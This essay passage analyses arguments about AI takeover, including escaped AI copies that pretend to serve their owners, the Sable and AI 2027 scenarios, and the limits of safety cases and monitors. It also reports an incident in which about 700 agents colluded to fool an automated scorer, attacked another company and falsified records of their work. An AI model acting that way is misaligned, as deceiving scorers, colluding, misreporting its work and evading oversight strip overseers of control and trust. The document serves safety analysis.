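Step 4 is the least certain, because people could cut off the power. Cold Takes calls its answer to this "necessarily speculative". The copies might pretend to work for their owners while using the servers for themselves, and might behave well until they were strong enough to win. Karnofsky compares them to rebels, who mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. He also thinks limiting the number of copies might not be safe, because a single escaped copy could rent computers and multiply without much competition.

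The web developer Maciej Cegłowski has questioned whether an AI without a body could do much. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, paraphrases his example that Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat, but his intelligence gave him little power to control one. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier. It adds that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

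Cegłowski also mentions the emus that outmanoeuvred the Australian army in the 1930s. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, which is why people who once fought rats with clubs now use traps, poison and birth control. This reply is fair for rats, but it depends on the encounters continuing for long enough.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies cooperating. He accepts that a balance of power between rival AI systems would address many horror stories about AI, but thinks it would not help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with people's. He therefore concludes only that large numbers of human-level systems could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. He leaves whether they would do so to other essays.

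### What a scenario can show

Some writers have instead told stories about a takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes one about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that built it. Sable reasons in raw lists of numbers rather than language, and the story includes a global pandemic, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version.

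AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is longer and gives dates. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, summarises the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence in about a year. China has stolen the leading American company's model, so the race is close when the company's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and by 2030 the AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people survive.

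A story like this shows at most that some route to disaster exists, and only if every step could happen. Adding detail makes the story easier to check but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 details and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance of being right. With 50 such details, the chance is about 0.5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the supplement to their book. They say the Sable story "isn't a prediction" and that a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely. The AI Futures Project does aim at "predictive accuracy", but calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, but the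 writers' median dates were later. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast.

Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely answer to each of the big questions, then had to invent details they thought were unlikely. For example, they gave the AI systems a goal that they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because every other specific goal was also unlikely.

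A story that follows the most likely event at every step will be calmer than the real future is likely to be. In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the likelier option would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, although each one gives critics something else to call absurd.

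Stories written for people also leave out the strategies that matter most to the argument from missing concepts. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that an accurate story might seem less believable than theirs. Someone who went back to 1925 to describe social media would have to explain a series of inventions to people who had mostly never listened to a radio. So readers' ability to follow what Sable does is not evidence that they could follow a real superintelligence.

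Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on the claim that most paths end in disaster, much as most games against Stockfish end in defeat. An outcome can be likely even if every path to it is unlikely. If there were 1,000 mutually exclusive paths to disaster, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, the total chance would be 50%. But nobody can tell from one story how many such paths there are. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, though a hundred stories by the same two people would share the same assumptions.

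They invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intended). Whether that is unrealistic depends on the general arguments in the first part of their book, which they say their case rests on. A review in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, finds those arguments inconclusive about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

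Lifland's team tried to write a hopeful ending that relied less on luck, in which people had more than a few months to solve alignment, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This is some evidence that such a future is hard to reach. However, a few people searching may miss a good route, just as a panel of experts may miss a dangerous strategy.

### When the list of threats is incomplete

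Engineers often argue that a machine is safe by listing the ways it could cause harm and showing that each is unlikely. Suppose an AI company lists ten ways its system could cause a disaster and shows that its safeguards keep the chance of each below 0.1%. The combined chance of disaster from those ten is then less than 1%. If there is also a 5% chance of disaster in some way not on the list, the total could be nearly 6%, and better safeguards against the ten listed ways could not bring it below 5%.

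This method works well for lifts because inspectors have long experience of how lifts fail, and a lift does not search for faults they overlooked. An AI with a goal that its safeguards block might search for routes the company overlooked. Blocking nine routes could then lead it to use a tenth, so the company could not treat the routes it missed as rare accidents.

A list of threats also determines what people watch for. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring systems rely on categories people can specify, such as deception or power-seeking, and that these may cover only part of what happens inside a model. Monitoring effects also helps. For example, a bank can block any transfer above a certain size without knowing the reason for it. But someone still has to decide which effects matter, and an agent could evade the limit by splitting one large transfer into many small ones.

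A different kind of safety argument relies on measuring what the system cannot do. Suppose every route to disaster requires at least a week of unaided work, and tests show that the system loses track of its task within an hour. Then it can't follow any of those routes, including ones nobody has thought of.

This kind of argument can still fail. It assumes that every route takes a week, including routes nobody has listed, and that would be false if many copies could divide the work into one-hour pieces. Tests can also miss an ability if the system holds back or later gets better tools. Even a sound result applies only to the system tested, so the company has to start again when it trains a stronger one.

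Tests may eventually show that a system can do something dangerous. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. The tests don't show whether it would want to. The company can then no longer argue that the system is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to argue from the system's goals or from restrictions on what it can access.

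### Could the same argument justify any fear?

People can answer any proposed safeguard with "It will find a way you cannot imagine", so critics ask what could count against that claim. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among its critiques of the book. Cegłowski made a related complaint in his talk, which MIRI paraphrases as a warning that people who take superintelligence seriously may lose touch with reality and drift into abstract thought. He also compared them to people throughout history who expected the world to be transformed soon, nearly all of whom were wrong.

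MIRI admits that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", and says researchers should state their ideas precisely enough that others could disprove them. But it rejects the argument that a claim is wrong because similar claims were wrong before. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, and someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. People have to examine the engineering to know who is right.

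MIRI then proposes a standard for arguments that nobody can test directly. A useful argument should be more persuasive when its conclusion is true than when it is false. For example, insulting a clown to discredit his arithmetic works equally well whether he says that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, but showing that his claim implies 0 = 1 works only if he says 5.

By this standard, "it will find a way you cannot imagine" is worthless without evidence about the agent and its surroundings, because someone could say the same about a toaster. Unlike a toaster, which does not search for anything, a superintelligence would by definition search better than people. Most writers on both sides also agree that it would have far more options than a chess program.

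The sentence is a good reply to one argument, "we looked for a way and found none". If a panel would miss most dangerous strategies, its failure to find one barely lowers the probability that one exists. If that probability was one in a million before the search, it is still about one in a million afterwards. A poor search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger, so anyone who thinks the danger is large needs other reasons.

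MIRI's response gives several such reasons and says that its writer would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if any of them turned out to be false. They include the claims that an agent can gain power without becoming more benevolent, that more computing ability leads to more power, and that AI could improve itself in a loop with doubling times closer to weeks than years. At least the last claim can be tested, because researchers can measure how fast AI systems improve. None of these reasons depends on people being unable to describe an AI's strategies.

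The argument from missing concepts makes additional claims, and each would lead us to expect different observations.

| Claim about more capable systems | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot list their strategies in advance | Experts write down every way they think a system might break a rule, and it repeatedly finds others | The lists nearly always contain what the system does, even as systems improve |
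| People cannot recognise a good strategy when shown it | Experts who see plans beforehand cannot tell the ones that work from the ones that fail | Experts pick out the plans that work |
| The strategies have no short description in human concepts | After long study, with full records, nobody can write an account that helps others recognise the next case | A newcomer who reads a few pages can recognise the next case |

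The program that beat KataGo, for example, is evidence for the first claim and against the third. Since the claims are about systems far more capable than today's, we would learn more from how such results change over several generations of AI than from any single result.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test of the first and third claims. Afterwards, OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

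In a separate essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, whose report Karnofsky had used, listed five things she had been very wrong about. Even after OpenAI announced the attack, she assumed that a few agents had broken out independently to get the answers to their tasks. In fact, about 700 agents had worked together, and most were trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark them so that they could fool it. She had also not expected them to message each other so much, to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying records of what they had done.

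So an expert who knew roughly what had happened still formed the wrong picture. This supports the claim that people cannot list strategies in advance, but only as it applies to the details of those strategies. Karnofsky had imagined AI systems that found security holes in a company's servers and hid their activity there. *AI 2027* described agents that could hack into servers and avoid detection. People had anticipated this general kind of behaviour without predicting when it would happen, how many agents would take part or what they would want.

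The evidence goes against the third claim. Wijk and colleagues explain in ordinary English what the agents did and why, and a reader needs no new concepts to follow the explanation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for a way to cheat, found one another, divided up the work, and attacked another company for clues about the scorer.

The agents developed some vocabulary of their own. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by cheating and expected the scorer to notice. The investigators learned such terms from context, sometimes slowly. They thought one recurring word meant a stage in a project until their third visit, when they found out it was an agent's name. They also marked a few passages of the agents' reasoning that they could not confidently interpret.

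The amount of material was a much bigger obstacle. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

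Those AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a dishonest act without making clear it was dishonest. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but a purely human investigation would have been impossible in the time they had.

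They also could not rule out that the AI readers had lied to them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. A short English description may therefore exist but be hard to trust if people can get it only from an AI whose work they cannot fully check.

One incident can show that people sometimes understand AI behaviour they failed to predict, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems. These agents wrote their reasoning in English. Later systems may not, and written reasoning does not always match how a model reaches its decisions. Also, investigators can only report behaviour that somebody noticed and could make sense of, so an action that nobody could describe might not have appeared as an incident.

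Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. This could lead to a takeover, in her view, if the group recruited newer models and the company handed them more of its work. Her estimate is based on her impression of how much AI behaviour changed between two points, not on a measured trend, and the later steps depend on how companies and governments respond.

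In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport blames the people who ran the tests. He says OpenAI took a common kind of AI agent, removed its restrictions and released large numbers of these agents into a poorly secured environment. Cotra and Newport could both be right, since careless testing can reveal an existing dangerous tendency.

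To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an examination could take weeks or months, and the July investigation did not include one. Future investigators may also have less reliable records. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead.
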